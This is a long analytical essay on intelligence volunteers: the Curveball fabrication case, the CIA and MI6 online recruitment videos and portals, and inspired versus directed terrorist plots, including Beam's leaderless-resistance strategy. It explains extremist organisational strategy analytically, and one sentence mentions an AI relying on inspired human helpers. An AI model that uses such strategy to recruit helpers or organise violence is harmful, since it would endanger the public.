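The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Interagency Source Registry* (1957) collects five years of papers by American intelligence chiefs on how to stop fabricators. In July 1952 they agreed that each agency would send descriptions of its foreign sources to the CIA, which would check them against its files. If a known fabricator seemed likely to keep selling information, the CIA would "burn" him by sending a notice about him to other agencies and friendly foreign services. In 1953 a working group proposed that each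 notice include a list of every report based on the source's information, but the agencies did not approve the proposal's terms.

The chiefs tried again in January 1957. Representatives of the FBI, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Staff said their organisations did not expect to take an active part. The procedures the committee considered that spring no longer required a list of tainted reports. To protect sources, the agencies would register a date and place of birth, a country of operation and a code number, but no name. If two entries had the same birth details, the register's staff would alert both agencies. A fabricator could avoid a match by giving each buyer a different birthday, and the register was no help against fabricators nobody had caught yet. An agency could also go on using a source after seeing the evidence against him.

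### Curveball

One of the most consequential recent fabricators was an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American officials codenamed Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany and told its foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He counts as a volunteer in the broad American sense, which includes asylum seekers. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, describes how his story reached the United Nations.

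Curveball said that the office where he worked had begun the secret programme in 1995 to evade UN weapons inspectors. One mobile unit had supposedly started production as early as 1997. He also claimed to have been present when a production accident killed 12 workers in 1998. The BND would not let the Americans question him, but it passed on summaries of its interviews. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports from him.

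The DIA's human intelligence branch did not try to check who Curveball was. It saw itself as a "conduit" and thought a source was validated if analysts found his information credible. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, found Curveball's credible. His descriptions were detailed and technically sound, and American contractors confirmed that his design would work. UN inspectors had also found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". This was reasonable evidence that Iraq could have built the mobile laboratories he described, but a competent engineer could have described a working design even if nobody had built it.

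The CIA received at least seven warnings before the war.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official met Curveball to look for medical signs of exposure to a biological agent. He seemed hung over and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none. | The medical result was inconclusive. WINPAC analysts heard that he might be an alcoholic but still trusted his reports. |
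| Early 2001 | The BND said he was "out of control" and could not find him. | The CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies. |
| 2001 | Images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile units used. | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service said parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators. | That service still thought much of his reporting was true, and WINPAC remained confident. |
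| Autumn 2002 | A BND representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. | The division chief says he passed this on, but he did not yet know how much depended on Curveball. |
| December 2002 | One of the division chief's officers argued that nobody had properly vetted him. | A WINPAC analyst defended him and prevailed. |
| January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany reported that nobody had been able to verify his information. | His claims stayed in a speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell was about to give. |

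The officer who objected in December had noticed that Curveball was more helpful when he needed help settling in Germany. His reports had improved markedly over time, then declined after he received the right to stay. She also pointed out that the supposed corroboration only showed that he had visited certain places, and that he could have learned some of the rest from public sources. The WINPAC analyst, whose expertise was in weapons, questioned whether she knew Curveball's reporting well enough to judge it. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master of the case", but the officer was right about Curveball's reliability.

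By then the US intelligence agencies had already published their formal estimate, in October 2002. It stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. These were Curveball and three people who had supplied one report each. One of the three took back his story a year later, and the DIA already knew that another was a fabricator.

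Powell addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, he held up a vial of powder and said that if it were a biological weapon, it could kill thousands. The division chief later told the commission that he had phoned George Tenet, the CIA's director, the night before the speech to warn him about Curveball. Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission found no evidence that anyone in the CIA's leadership had told Powell about the doubts, though he was trying to remove weak claims from his speech.

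American-led forces invaded Iraq in March and soon found two trailers that the CIA took to be mobile laboratories. When officials showed Curveball photographs of them, he said that some parts resembled the equipment he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen, and they found no mobile weapons programme. Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, and travel records showed that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident.

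By the end of October 2003, WINPAC analysts in Iraq had reported that Curveball's information was "all false". The CIA was reluctant to admit this because of how it would look to its leaders and to "downtown" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. It withdrew his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion.

The CIA concluded that he had probably lied to get permanent asylum. The agency found no evidence that any organisation had directed him, including the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that had supplied other false sources. Even a perfect test for hostile control would therefore have cleared him. It is unclear whether the United States would have invaded without his reports, since its intelligence agencies were just as confident that Iraq had chemical weapons.

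### Shaaban and Khalife

America's opponents receive worthless offers too. Shaaban Shaaban, an Indiana truck driver and one of the 209 people in Herbig's study, went to Baghdad in late 2002 and offered to sell Iraqi intelligence the names of American agents for $3 million. He also promised to organise supporters for Iraq. He had neither the names nor the supporters, but an American court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison.

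Daniel Khalife had more to offer. He was a teenage soldier in the British Army's Royal Corps of Signals when he contacted people linked to Iranian intelligence on his own initiative. They left him $2,000 in a dog-waste bag in a north London park. Many of the documents he sent them were forgeries, but he also passed on some genuine military information and collected the names of special forces soldiers. He had also offered to work for MI6 as a double agent, and he claimed at his trial that he had only wanted to help Britain. A jury convicted him of spying in November 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years and three months.

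Iranian officers could have confirmed that Khalife was a soldier with access to military systems, but this would have helped them little in judging whether a particular document was genuine. His forgeries could have misled them even though Britain had not sent him. He could also have harmed Britain, because a list of soldiers' names is useful to an opponent even when it comes with forged documents.

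### Notices, corroboration and pay

Fabricator notices protect a service only if they reach the people who are using the false reports. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice about a source, introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, who had also described mobile laboratories. It did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and realise that it applied to the report they were reading. By July they were using his claims again, and the claims went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended both meetings held to check the speech, but did not realise that the information came from this source.

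The list of affected reports that the working group proposed in 1953 would have addressed this problem. The DIA has since begun reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. But when the commission reported in 2005, the agencies still had no electronic record of which sources each finished assessment relied on. A service could therefore withdraw a false report while the conclusions drawn from it stayed in circulation.

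Independent corroboration is a stronger safeguard, but officials can easily think they have it when they don't. The commission noted that successive items in the president's daily intelligence briefing could look like accumulating evidence even when they all came from one source. A second source helps only if he has his own access and confirms the part of the story that is in doubt. Requiring corroboration for everything would also exclude valuable reports, because the best volunteers know things that nobody else can report. Such a rule would have excluded much of what Adolf Tolkachev told the CIA about new Soviet weapons.

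Paying a source for each report encourages him to write more reports. A service can instead pay a regular salary, or hold back some of the money until it has checked the material. Sources paid by volume don't always invent material. The Germans paid Elyesa Bazna £15,000 for each roll of film, and his photographs were genuine, although Camp recounts that the money was counterfeit. A salaried source may still invent things to keep his salary, and many volunteers aren't paid at all. Of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, 68% received no money. Curveball wanted asylum. A government can decide an asylum claim separately from the intelligence interviews, but the applicant may not believe that it will.

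### The cost to the recipient

Checking volunteers takes time from officers who could be running productive sources. Suppose five out of 100 volunteers are genuine and checking each one takes an officer two weeks. Finding those five would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years of one officer's time. The service could save time by quickly rejecting the least plausible volunteers, but it might then turn away someone like Tolkachev, who did not look very promising at first.

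Accepting a false volunteer can do far more harm, particularly if he confirms what the service already believes. When Bazna's genuine documents pointed to an Allied victory, the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, insisted that they showed divisions among the Allies. By contrast, American analysts were inclined to believe Curveball's false claims, because they had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to let Iraq deceive them again.

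Largely because of Curveball, the American agencies went from thinking that Iraq could have biological weapons to stating that it did. His story also changed how they interpreted evidence that contradicted it. In a memorandum to a senior policymaker, the CIA acknowledged that UN inspectors had searched for the mobile laboratories for years without success, and took this to mean that Iraq had hidden them well.

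## Public invitations to foreign officials

An intelligence service that wants more volunteers can issue an open invitation, which is a public message telling unknown people how to offer their help. The service chooses an audience, such as Chinese army officers, describes troubles they may recognise, and gives them a way to get in touch. The people who respond select themselves, as walk-ins do, but they are responding to a message the service made to attract them.

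An open invitation removes some of the obstacles earlier volunteers faced. An official who can make contact online doesn't have to approach a watched embassy. He also knows the intelligence service wants to hear from him, whereas Adolf Tolkachev had to keep trying for more than a year before the CIA replied. An invitation can't give anyone access to secrets, though, so its value depends on whether people who already have access see it.

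Public invitations also suit a service whose officers cannot easily meet people. *CIA makes recruiting push for spies in China* (Boccia, 2025) quotes a CIA official who said that, because of pervasive technical surveillance, the agency could no longer recruit sources as it had 20 years earlier. It had to "go where the people go", which meant online.

### From instructions to drama

In 2022, the year Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CIA posted instructions in Russian for contacting it. In 2023 it added videos in which Russian characters decide to spy for the agency. Sir Richard Moore, the head of MI6 (formally the Secret Intelligence Service, or SIS), made a similar appeal in Prague that July. He invited Russians appalled by the war to "join hands with us" and said that others had already done so over the previous 18 months (Moore, 2023, *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head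 of SIS, 19 July 2023*).

On 2 October 2024 the CIA published instructions in Mandarin, Korean and Farsi on how to contact it. The instructions used only text and graphics. The CIA (2024) said people around the world were already trying to reach it and that it wanted them to do so safely. Instructions like these mainly help people who have already decided to make contact.

The CIA released two Mandarin videos on 1 May 2025. Each runs for more than two minutes and follows a fictional member of the Chinese Communist Party who loses faith in the system and contacts the agency. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, told AP that the videos were "aimed at recruiting Chinese officials to steal secrets".

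MI6 followed in September 2025 with a dark-web portal called Silent Courier. The UK government's *New dark web portal launched to recruit spies to support UK security* acknowledges that the portal builds on the CIA's approach. Moore (2025) announced it in Istanbul, saying in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025* that many of MI6's best agents had been volunteers. He appealed first to Russians, then to anyone anywhere with sensitive information about terrorism or hostile intelligence activity. The launch video shows fictional people deciding to get in touch. Martin's *MI6 launches darkweb portal to recruit foreign spies* lists seven languages for the instructions, including Russian, Arabic and Urdu. The list does not include Mandarin or Farsi, although Moore named China and Iran as priorities in his speech.

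The CIA released another Mandarin instructional video in January 2026, then a drama for Chinese military officers on 12 February. On 24 February, while President Trump was considering strikes on Iran, it posted a message in Farsi. Free Malaysia Today's *CIA launches fresh social media push to recruit Iranians* (2026) reports that the agency asked people for their names, locations, job titles, and any useful information or skills they had. An officer would need these details to judge a volunteer's placement and access.

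### Fear, family and honour

The senior official in the May 2025 videos has risen through the party while watching the people above him "discarded like worn-out shoes". He realises he could be next and contacts the CIA to protect his family. The junior official was taught that obedience and hard work would bring him a great future, but he sees a few people taking what everyone was supposed to share.

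Both stories draw on real conditions. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* reports that the party punished 889,000 members for corruption in 2024, up from 182,000 in 2013. The CIA timed the military video more closely to events, releasing it less than three weeks after Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, fell in a purge. Its hero is a mid-level officer who sees capable colleagues lose their posts to political loyalists. "I cannot allow these madmen to shape my daughter's future world," he says in the translation Cohen gives in *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video*.

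These characters have the kind of personal crisis that often comes before spying, but the CIA presents their decision as responsible and even patriotic. A CIA official told Cohen that the officer was staying "true to his values". Moore likewise told Russians that they could "redeem the honour" of their country by working with MI6. An official who is frightened or ashamed may find it easier to act if he can think of himself as a good father or a patriot instead of a traitor.

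This kind of appeal is also hard to guard against. On ClearanceJobs, a website for Americans with security clearances, former CIA station chief Christopher Burgess describes a 2016 Chinese campaign that warned civil servants about "Dave", a red-headed foreigner who seduces one of them. A warning like that can help an official recognise a recruiter. It's little use against a video, because nobody approaches the viewer and his colleagues never see him with a new foreign friend.

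Some Chinese viewers thought the CIA had misjudged its audience. According to Global Voices, Wuyuesanren, a Chinese video blogger in Japan, argued that most senior officials' children had been forced to return to China, so any foreign link would endanger the family the official was supposed to be protecting. He said most idealists among the junior officials had already left the country or their government jobs. He also found the offices and clothes in the videos too luxurious to believe.

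### Views and sources

The two Mandarin videos from May 2025 drew more than five million views on YouTube and X on their first day. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 12 March that the campaign had passed 100 million views on YouTube, citing tallies posted by an online critic of the Chinese Communist Party. Two videos released in the previous 30 days accounted for 82 million of those views.

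The number of views is a poor guide to the number of offers. One person can watch several times, and many viewers may be journalists, Chinese people living abroad or people who dislike the CIA. China blocks YouTube, though CIA officials say enough people get around the block. On Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform, the January 2026 video trended briefly but attracted little engagement, according to StratNews Global's *U.S. Spy Agency Goes Public with Mandarin Outreach*.

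The CIA says the campaign has produced sources. It described its Russian effort as successful in 2024, and an official told Cohen in February 2026 that the Mandarin videos had led to new sources inside China. In CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, an official says "more and more people with insights on China" are volunteering through the agency's dark-web site. But the agency declined to give CBS News any figures, and Klepper (2026) reports in *CIA’s social media guide to evading Iranian internet restrictions racks up millions* that it would not disclose what earlier videos had brought in.

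MI6 has revealed even less. Blaise Metreweli, Moore's successor, gave her first major public speech as chief three months after Silent Courier launched, and did not mention it. She said only that officers were finding people with "the courage to step forward", which could describe volunteers or recruits (Metreweli, 2025, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*).

The official who spoke to CBS News also argued, "If the videos didn't work, we wouldn't be releasing more videos." This is weak evidence. A video costs little compared with the value of one well-placed source, so the CIA might reasonably keep making them even if none had succeeded yet. The agency also has reasons to claim success whatever the results, since the claim may encourage hesitant officials and worry their governments.

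A count of new sources would not show how many came forward because of the videos. Suppose 20 people with useful access contact the CIA after seeing a video, but 15 of them would have found another way to reach it. The video would have added five sources, though it may also have made contact safer for the other 15. The CIA has said that people were already trying to reach it, which suggests that the number who would have made contact anyway could be large. The campaign has probably produced some sources, given how many people saw it and how consistently officials say it has, but there is no public basis for estimating whether there are three or a hundred.

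### How China responded

The Chinese government condemned the campaign. After the February 2026 video, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would take "all necessary measures" against infiltration and sabotage. Burgess treats the strong reaction as a sign that the message is effective, but a government would probably condemn a public appeal to its army officers whether or not any of them answered it.

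Online responses were mostly hostile or mocking. In May 2025 a video blogger in Guangzhou used AI to make a parody of the CIA's videos. Its narrator, an American called John, complains that Wall Street manipulates finance and politicians take bribes, and the blogger urges Americans to fight for freedom. Pro-China influencers shared it widely. Other Weibo users recalled that China had destroyed an earlier CIA network and argued that the United States could not protect its informants.

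These reactions show that the videos did not win over the Chinese public, but an army officer who found the appeal persuasive would hardly say so on Weibo. The campaign could offend almost everyone who saw it and still succeed if a few people with access to important secrets responded.

Hu Xijin, a commentator for the state-funded *Global Times*, thought the CIA mainly wanted to "muddy the waters" by making Chinese officials suspect one another, rather than to recruit spies. China would then have to spend time and money investigating them. No CIA official has publicly confirmed this. Such suspicion is a plausible side effect, however, and it makes the agency's claim that the videos "work" harder to interpret, because a video that recruited nobody might still be worth making if it led the Chinese army to distrust its own officers.

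### What an invitation costs

An open invitation attracts useless messages along with valuable ones. If one view in 100,000 led to a message, 100 million views would bring 1,000 messages. One officer spending two weeks on each would need more than 38 years. Officers can quickly discard messages from people with no apparent access, which is one reason to ask for a job title, but they still have to vet the rest for plants and fabricators. A hostile service can also send as many false volunteers as it likes, because the contact details are public.

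Hostile intelligence services can exploit the invitation by impersonating the CIA. The agency warned about accounts claiming to represent it in its October 2024 post, reproduced in Deccan Herald's *CIA expands online recruitment of informants to China, Iran, North Korea*, and again with the May 2025 videos. A convincing imitation would work like the FBI's sting against Jonathan Toebbe, in which the would-be spy supplied the evidence against himself, but it could catch several people at once. The name, job and access details that help the CIA sort its messages would also let an impostor identify the sender as a traitor from his first message.

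Even the real site can only help with first contact. Emily Harding, an intelligence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Boccia that Chinese surveillance makes it "very, very hard to maintain contact" with a source. Business Recorder's *CIA makes new push to recruit Chinese military officers as informants* (2026) cites reports that China killed or imprisoned numerous American sources between 2010 and 2012. Hu said that if Chinese counterintelligence catches someone who responds, that person bears all the punishment and the CIA loses nothing. The volunteer does take nearly all the personal risk, but a service that cannot protect its sources will find it harder to attract more. The people most likely to answer in haste may also be those least able to judge that risk.

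Volunteers from Western countries face similar risks online. In October 2026, British authorities accused a 24-year-old military intelligence soldier of collecting secret information for Russia and trying to contact Moscow through the dark web, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Британского военного разведчика обвинили в шпионаже в пользу России* (2026). He has not been convicted.

Public invitations may also harm diplomatic relations. Desmond Shum, who wrote a memoir about corruption in the Chinese Communist Party, argued that Beijing would see the May 2025 videos as an attack on its control and that they could disrupt trade talks more than any tariff. Harding expected little effect on relations, since each country already knows that the other spies on it. A public appeal to betray the party is harder to ignore than secret recruitment, so Shum has a point that the videos were provocative,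 even if he exaggerated their consequences.

### Whether the people who respond are volunteers

The official who spoke to CBS News described people as "volunteering", while Ratcliffe called the videos an attempt at "recruiting". The distinction between volunteers and recruits depends on both who moved first and who did the persuading, which helps explain why both descriptions seem reasonable.

The CIA made the first move by publishing an invitation, but it approached nobody in particular, so an official who responds still counts as a volunteer. An officer who had already decided to spy before he saw the video, and was looking for a safe channel, needed no persuasion. One who had lost faith in his superiors but never thought of spying may have got the idea, and the justification for it, from the CIA. His case is poor evidence that people will come forward if nobody asks them.

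An open invitation can also conceal that it comes from an intelligence service. Reuters' *Chinese spies using online job platforms to recruit, Five Eyes security alliance* (2026) reports a warning from the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that Chinese military intelligence is using such platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information. Harding described Chinese recruiters in 2025 seeking laid-off American officials with security clearances online. An applicant who doesn't know that the employer is an intelligence service has offered to do a job, not to spy. The recruiter still has to draw him into espionage or keep him from realising what he is doing. By contrast, someone who answers the CIA's videos at least knows which service he is trying to reach.

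## Inspired attacks, directed attacks and leaderless resistance

The CIA uses videos to ask volunteers to get in touch. Terrorist movements have for decades publicly urged supporters to act alone and contact nobody, so their record helps to show what volunteers achieve for a cause when no handler directs them. In a directed attack, an organisation orders or guides the attackers, while in an inspired attack, people adopt the organisation's cause and act without contact or orders.

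### Six kinds of link

By the mid-2000s, analysts were dividing al-Qaeda's plots in the West into "top-down" and "bottom-up". Many plots fitted neither description, and analysts disagreed on how to classify the same plot. The Norwegian terrorism researchers Thomas Hegghammer and Petter Nesser proposed a finer scale in Perspectives on Terrorism's *Special Issue on the Islamic State* (2015). It classifies each plot by the closest known link between the attacker and the organisation.

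They collected reports of 69 serious jihadist plots in Western Europe, North America and Australia between January 2011 and June 2015. To count as serious, a plot needed an identifiable perpetrator, some evidence of weapons and a reasonably clear target. Thirty of the 69 had some connection to Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that then ruled parts of Iraq and Syria.

| Closest known link | Earlier example | Islamic State plots |
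|---|---|---|
| Training, and orders from top leaders | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | 0 |
| Training, and encouragement from mid-level members | Mohammed Merah's shootings in France, 2012 | 2 |
| Training only | An attempt to kill a Danish cartoonist, 2010 | 4 |
| Remote contact, with instructions | Rajib Karim's plot against airlines in Britain, 2010 | 2 |
| Remote contact, without instructions | Nidal Hasan's shooting at Fort Hood, Texas | 5 |
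| Sympathy, with no contact | Roshonara Choudhry's stabbing of a British MP, 2010 | 17 |

Only the 17 plots in the last row (57% of the total) were inspired in the strict sense. Members of Islamic State instructed or encouraged the attackers in four plots (13%). In the other nine (30%), the attackers had trained with the organisation or communicated with its members, but there was no evidence that anyone had told them to attack.

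Mehdi Nemmouche had trained with Islamic State in Syria before he shot four people dead at the Jewish Museum in Brussels in May 2014, but investigators found no sign that he was following orders. In Vienna, Islamic State members reportedly promised a 14-year-old boy $25,000 and a special position if he carried out an attack. Omar El-Hussein, who killed two people in Copenhagen in February 2015, declared his allegiance to the group on Facebook hours beforehand but had no known contact with it.

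Hegghammer and Nesser relied mainly on newspapers and court documents, which often miss private messages. They expected later evidence to reveal closer links in some cases, so 57% may be too high. Attackers who had no contact with Islamic State did not always act alone. Hegghammer and Nesser put Amedy Coulibaly's attack in Paris in January 2015 in the last row, although he had coordinated it with the brothers who attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

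According to HSToday, an American homeland security news site, researchers from 2016 on popularised the term "virtual planning" for plots in which Islamic State operatives guided attackers only through sustained online communication. A virtual planner does some of a handler's work, but he cannot meet the volunteer or see whether the volunteer follows his advice. He may not know who he is advising. In 2015, for example, a journalist from the *Sun*, a British newspaper, posed as a radical online and reportedly received instructions for an attack from Junaid Hussain, a British member of Islamic State in Syria.

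### How often plots succeed and how many people they kill

Hegghammer and Nesser call the first four types in the table high-involvement plots, because the organisation trained or instructed the attackers. They call the last two low-involvement plots. Ten of the 22 low-involvement plots ended in an attack (45%), compared with one of the eight high-involvement plots (13%), the Brussels shooting.

Low-involvement plots usually needed only one or two people and simple weapons, which gave the police less to discover. But there were only eight high-involvement plots, and if the 11 completed attacks were scattered at random among all 30 plots, that group would contain one or none about 11% of the time. The comparison may also overstate how often low-involvement plots succeed. Someone who considers an attack, tells nobody and changes his mind will not appear in any dataset, whereas an abandoned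 plot with a foreign organiser is more likely to leave messages or travel records.

The completed attacks killed an average of 1.4 people each, or about 15 in total. Four died in Brussels, leaving about 11 deaths from the ten low-involvement attacks. With the foiled plots included, each group caused about one death for every two plots.

This apparent equality depends heavily on when the data end. Five months after that point, in November 2015, a team sent by Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris. Adding that attack alone to the high-involvement group would raise its average from 0.5 deaths per plot to about 15. Inspired attackers can also kill on a large scale. In June 2016, a gunman who declared allegiance to Islamic State killed 49 people in Orlando. A few extreme cases can therefore change the ranking, and an average from a quiet period is a poor guide to the worst that either kind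 of attacker can do.

The full set of 69 plots is a somewhat better test of the effect of experience, though not of the effect of orders. Sixteen plots included at least one foreign fighter, meaning someone who had gone abroad to join a jihadist group. Three of these plots (19%) ended in attacks, which killed an average of 7.3 people. About 30% of the other 53 plots ended in attacks, but these killed an average of 1.2 people. When foiled plots are included, the average was about 1.4 deaths per plot with foreign fighters and 0.4 per plot without them.

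Experienced attackers were thus less likely to reach their target, but killed more people when they did. Between 1990 and 2010, however, plots with foreign fighters had gone ahead more often than plots without them. Hegghammer and Nesser suggest that intelligence services have since become better at tracking people who return from wars abroad. If so, inspired plots succeeded more often partly because the authorities were focused on returning fighters.

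Recent European figures show that small attacks remain difficult to stop. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* records 24 jihadist attacks in the EU in 2025, of which 15 were foiled and nine went ahead, three more than in 2024. Those nine attacks killed five people and injured 81. The Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* reports that attacks across all ideologies fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, and that 22 of the 45 were completed.

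In 2025, 38% of jihadist attacks were completed, almost the same proportion as for the Islamic State plots of 2011 to 2015. The two sets of figures cover different countries and use different definitions, so the match may be a coincidence. Europol classifies attacks by ideology and outcome rather than by the attackers' link to an organisation, so its totals cannot show how many were inspired.

### Whether a public call produces attacks

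On 22 September 2014 Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, Islamic State's chief spokesman, called on sympathisers to kill people in Western countries without asking anyone's advice. Hegghammer and Nesser found 21 low-involvement plots between that month and June 2015, and none in the previous two years. They strongly suspected that the speech contributed to the increase.

Only a small part of the increase in plots connected to Islamic State seems to have come from people who would have attacked anyway and began to do so in its name. There were 26 such plots in the year from July 2014, compared with about one a year before then. If these plotters had only switched allegiance, other jihadist plots should have fallen by a similar number, but they fell only from about nine a year to seven.

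But the timing does not prove that the speech was responsible. Islamic State had declared a caliphate that June, and an American-led coalition began bombing it in August. Either event could have moved sympathisers to act. Some of the American plots might never have become serious without the government's help. Undercover operatives took part in at least 11 plots in the United States, but in none in Europe or Australia.

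Al-Qaeda had also called on sympathisers to act alone in the early 2010s, particularly through its English-language magazine *Inspire*, but few people responded. Australia had no sympathiser plots linked to al-Qaeda between 2010 and 2013, then seven linked to Islamic State between September 2014 and May 2015. Islamic State may have benefited from al-Qaeda's earlier propaganda, and it could also point to a state it had created.

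Adnani's speech was an open invitation, much like the CIA's videos, so the attacks that followed are weak evidence that people will help a cause without being asked.

### Beam's case for leaderless resistance

Leaderless resistance uses this lack of direction as a strategy, with individuals and small cells acting for a shared cause without a chain of command. The best-known argument for it is *Leaderless Resistance* by Louis Beam (1992), an American white supremacist and Ku Klux Klan member. Beam credited the idea to Ulius Amoss, an anti-communist who proposed it in 1962 in case communists took over the United States.

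Beam first wrote the essay in 1983. According to the SPLC's *Louis Beam*, a profile by an American group that monitors extremists, a jury acquitted him and his co-defendants of sedition in 1988. He then started a magazine, *The Seditionist*, and published the revised version there. He wrote for people who expected the government to infiltrate any group they joined.

Beam begins with the "pyramid", an organisation with a leader at the top and members at the bottom. An informer can expose everyone below him and often some people above him. Communist parties reduced this danger by dividing members into cells that did not know about one another, but a central headquarters still coordinated the cells and paid for them. Beam's movement had no such headquarters or money, so he proposed "phantom cells", sometimes of only one person, that would never report to anyone. They would follow the news and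 act when they thought the time was right. People with the same beliefs, he argued, would tend to respond to events in similar ways without orders.

The strategy does protect a movement from being destroyed all at once. If five unconnected plots each have a 45% chance of going ahead, as the low-involvement plots did in Hegghammer and Nesser's data, the police have only about a 5% chance of stopping all five. If the five belonged to one organisation, a single informer might expose them all.

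Beam's claim that shared beliefs can replace communication is less convincing. His main historical example is the committees of correspondence, which American colonists formed before the Revolution. He says they acted without central direction, but he also describes them passing information from colony to colony, the kind of communication his phantom cells would have to do without.

The idea has spread beyond Beam's movement. *Patriot Front and Active Clubs*, a report by the extremism research group ISD, notes that the jihadist strategist Abu Musab al-Suri promoted a similar approach. It also describes the American white nationalist Robert Rundo's plan for a decentralised scene that would be less likely to collapse if its leaders got into trouble.

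### A sign of weakness

Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist, accepts that leaderless cells are hard to infiltrate but regards a movement's decision to rely on them as "an admission of failure". His paper *Leaderless resistance today* describes the strategy as a last attempt to keep a struggle going against a much stronger opponent. Beam came close to conceding this when he called the strategy "a child of necessity" and said the alternatives had proved unworkable.

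Garfinkel's main objection to leaderless resistance is that independent cells can destroy property and sometimes kill people, but a movement needs some way of making decisions to turn violence into political change. Someone has to choose demands, negotiate, and persuade supporters to stop when they have won something. A movement without leaders cannot promise that the attacks will end, so its opponents have little reason to make concessions. Garfinkel also thinks such movements are unlikely to become less violent over time, whereas some hierarchical groups have largely given up terrorism because it threatened the organisation's survival.

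When no one gives orders, publicity can influence which targets people choose. Garfinkel's example is an attack on a car dealership by the Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of environmental activists. News of it could give other people the idea of attacking another dealership. People imitate successful, widely reported actions and forget the failures. This gives the movement some direction, but journalists' choices may affect that direction as much as the wishes of the movement's thinkers do.

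Campaigns that appear leaderless may also have more organisation than they admit. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in England in 1999 as a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company. SHAC said it had no official members and did not organise illegal acts. But Garfinkel points out that somebody had to run its websites, obtain confidential documents and tell supporters when and where to protest. By the end of 2002 Huntingdon had lost its stock market dealers, its commercial banks and its insurer, and the British government was arranging banking and insurance for it.

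SHAC concentrated thousands of sympathisers on one company, Huntingdon, and the firms it depended on. The sympathisers could hardly have done this if each had chosen a target independently. But SHAC's control was imperfect, and activists in Boston harassed a manager at Huntingdon's insurer who apparently had nothing to do with the Huntingdon account.

The historian Kathleen Belew argues in Boston Review that leaderless resistance has allowed white power activists to disguise how much they organise. If she is right, some of the movement's successes may be due to the organisation it claimed to have abandoned. VOX-Pol's *Unpacking the Role of Leadership in Decentralized Extremist Networks*, a summary of a peer-reviewed study, reports that networks without a command structure can still have influential leaders, including prominent ideologues such as the neo-Nazi James Mason.

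European security services see the far right becoming more decentralised, according to *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 41 official reports from services in 23 EU countries. It describes an increasingly loose online network of right-wing extremists that sometimes helps to bring about violence offline. But the services most often named jihadist terrorism as their priority, and Europol counted only five right-wing terrorist attacks in 2025, one of them completed. Decentralisation may help a movement survive without making it especially effective.

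### What inspiration gains and gives up

An organisation that inspires attacks can reach far more people than it could train or advise, with almost no extra effort for each additional person. Investigators also have no messages between the attacker and a handler to intercept. They can still detect inspired attackers, since 12 of the 22 low-involvement Islamic State plots never reached execution. Attackers can give themselves away by talking to friends, posting online or trying to buy weapons from the wrong person, but the police have to find each of them separately.

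Inspiration also allows leaders to deny responsibility. Garfinkel suggests that an American writer who encourages violence in general terms might claim free speech protection, although, judging by a federal court ruling, this defence would fail if the writer's words amounted to a "true threat". Islamic State, by contrast, wanted credit for attacks. Its magazine *Dabiq* praised attackers in Australia, North America and Europe as the organisation's own, including several with whom the group had no known contact. The group could wait to see which attacks succeeded before claiming them.

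In return, the organisation gives up control over when people act and whom they attack. The Paris attackers of January 2015 even ignored the hostility between the groups they claimed to serve. Coulibaly acted for Islamic State and the brothers for al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, while Islamic State was fighting al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria. The organisation also has to accept whatever skills its sympathisers have. Few who respond are likely to hold positions with unusual access, and a terrorist leader or AI relying on inspired helpers would have no way to move them into such positions.

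Hassan Abujihaad, the sailor in Herbig's study who disclosed his battle group's planned movements to a jihadist website, was an exception because he already had valuable access. On Hegghammer and Nesser's scale, his case resembles remote contact without instructions, although he supplied information instead of carrying out an attack.

The plans were useful only to someone who could reach the ships before they had passed. Abujihaad wrote to a publisher of jihadist videos, not to an intelligence service with officers ready to use what he sent, and nobody attacked the battle group. John Walker's key lists also went out of date, but he was supplying the KGB, which had the machines to use them and a schedule for collecting more.

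## Volunteer campaigns that organise themselves online

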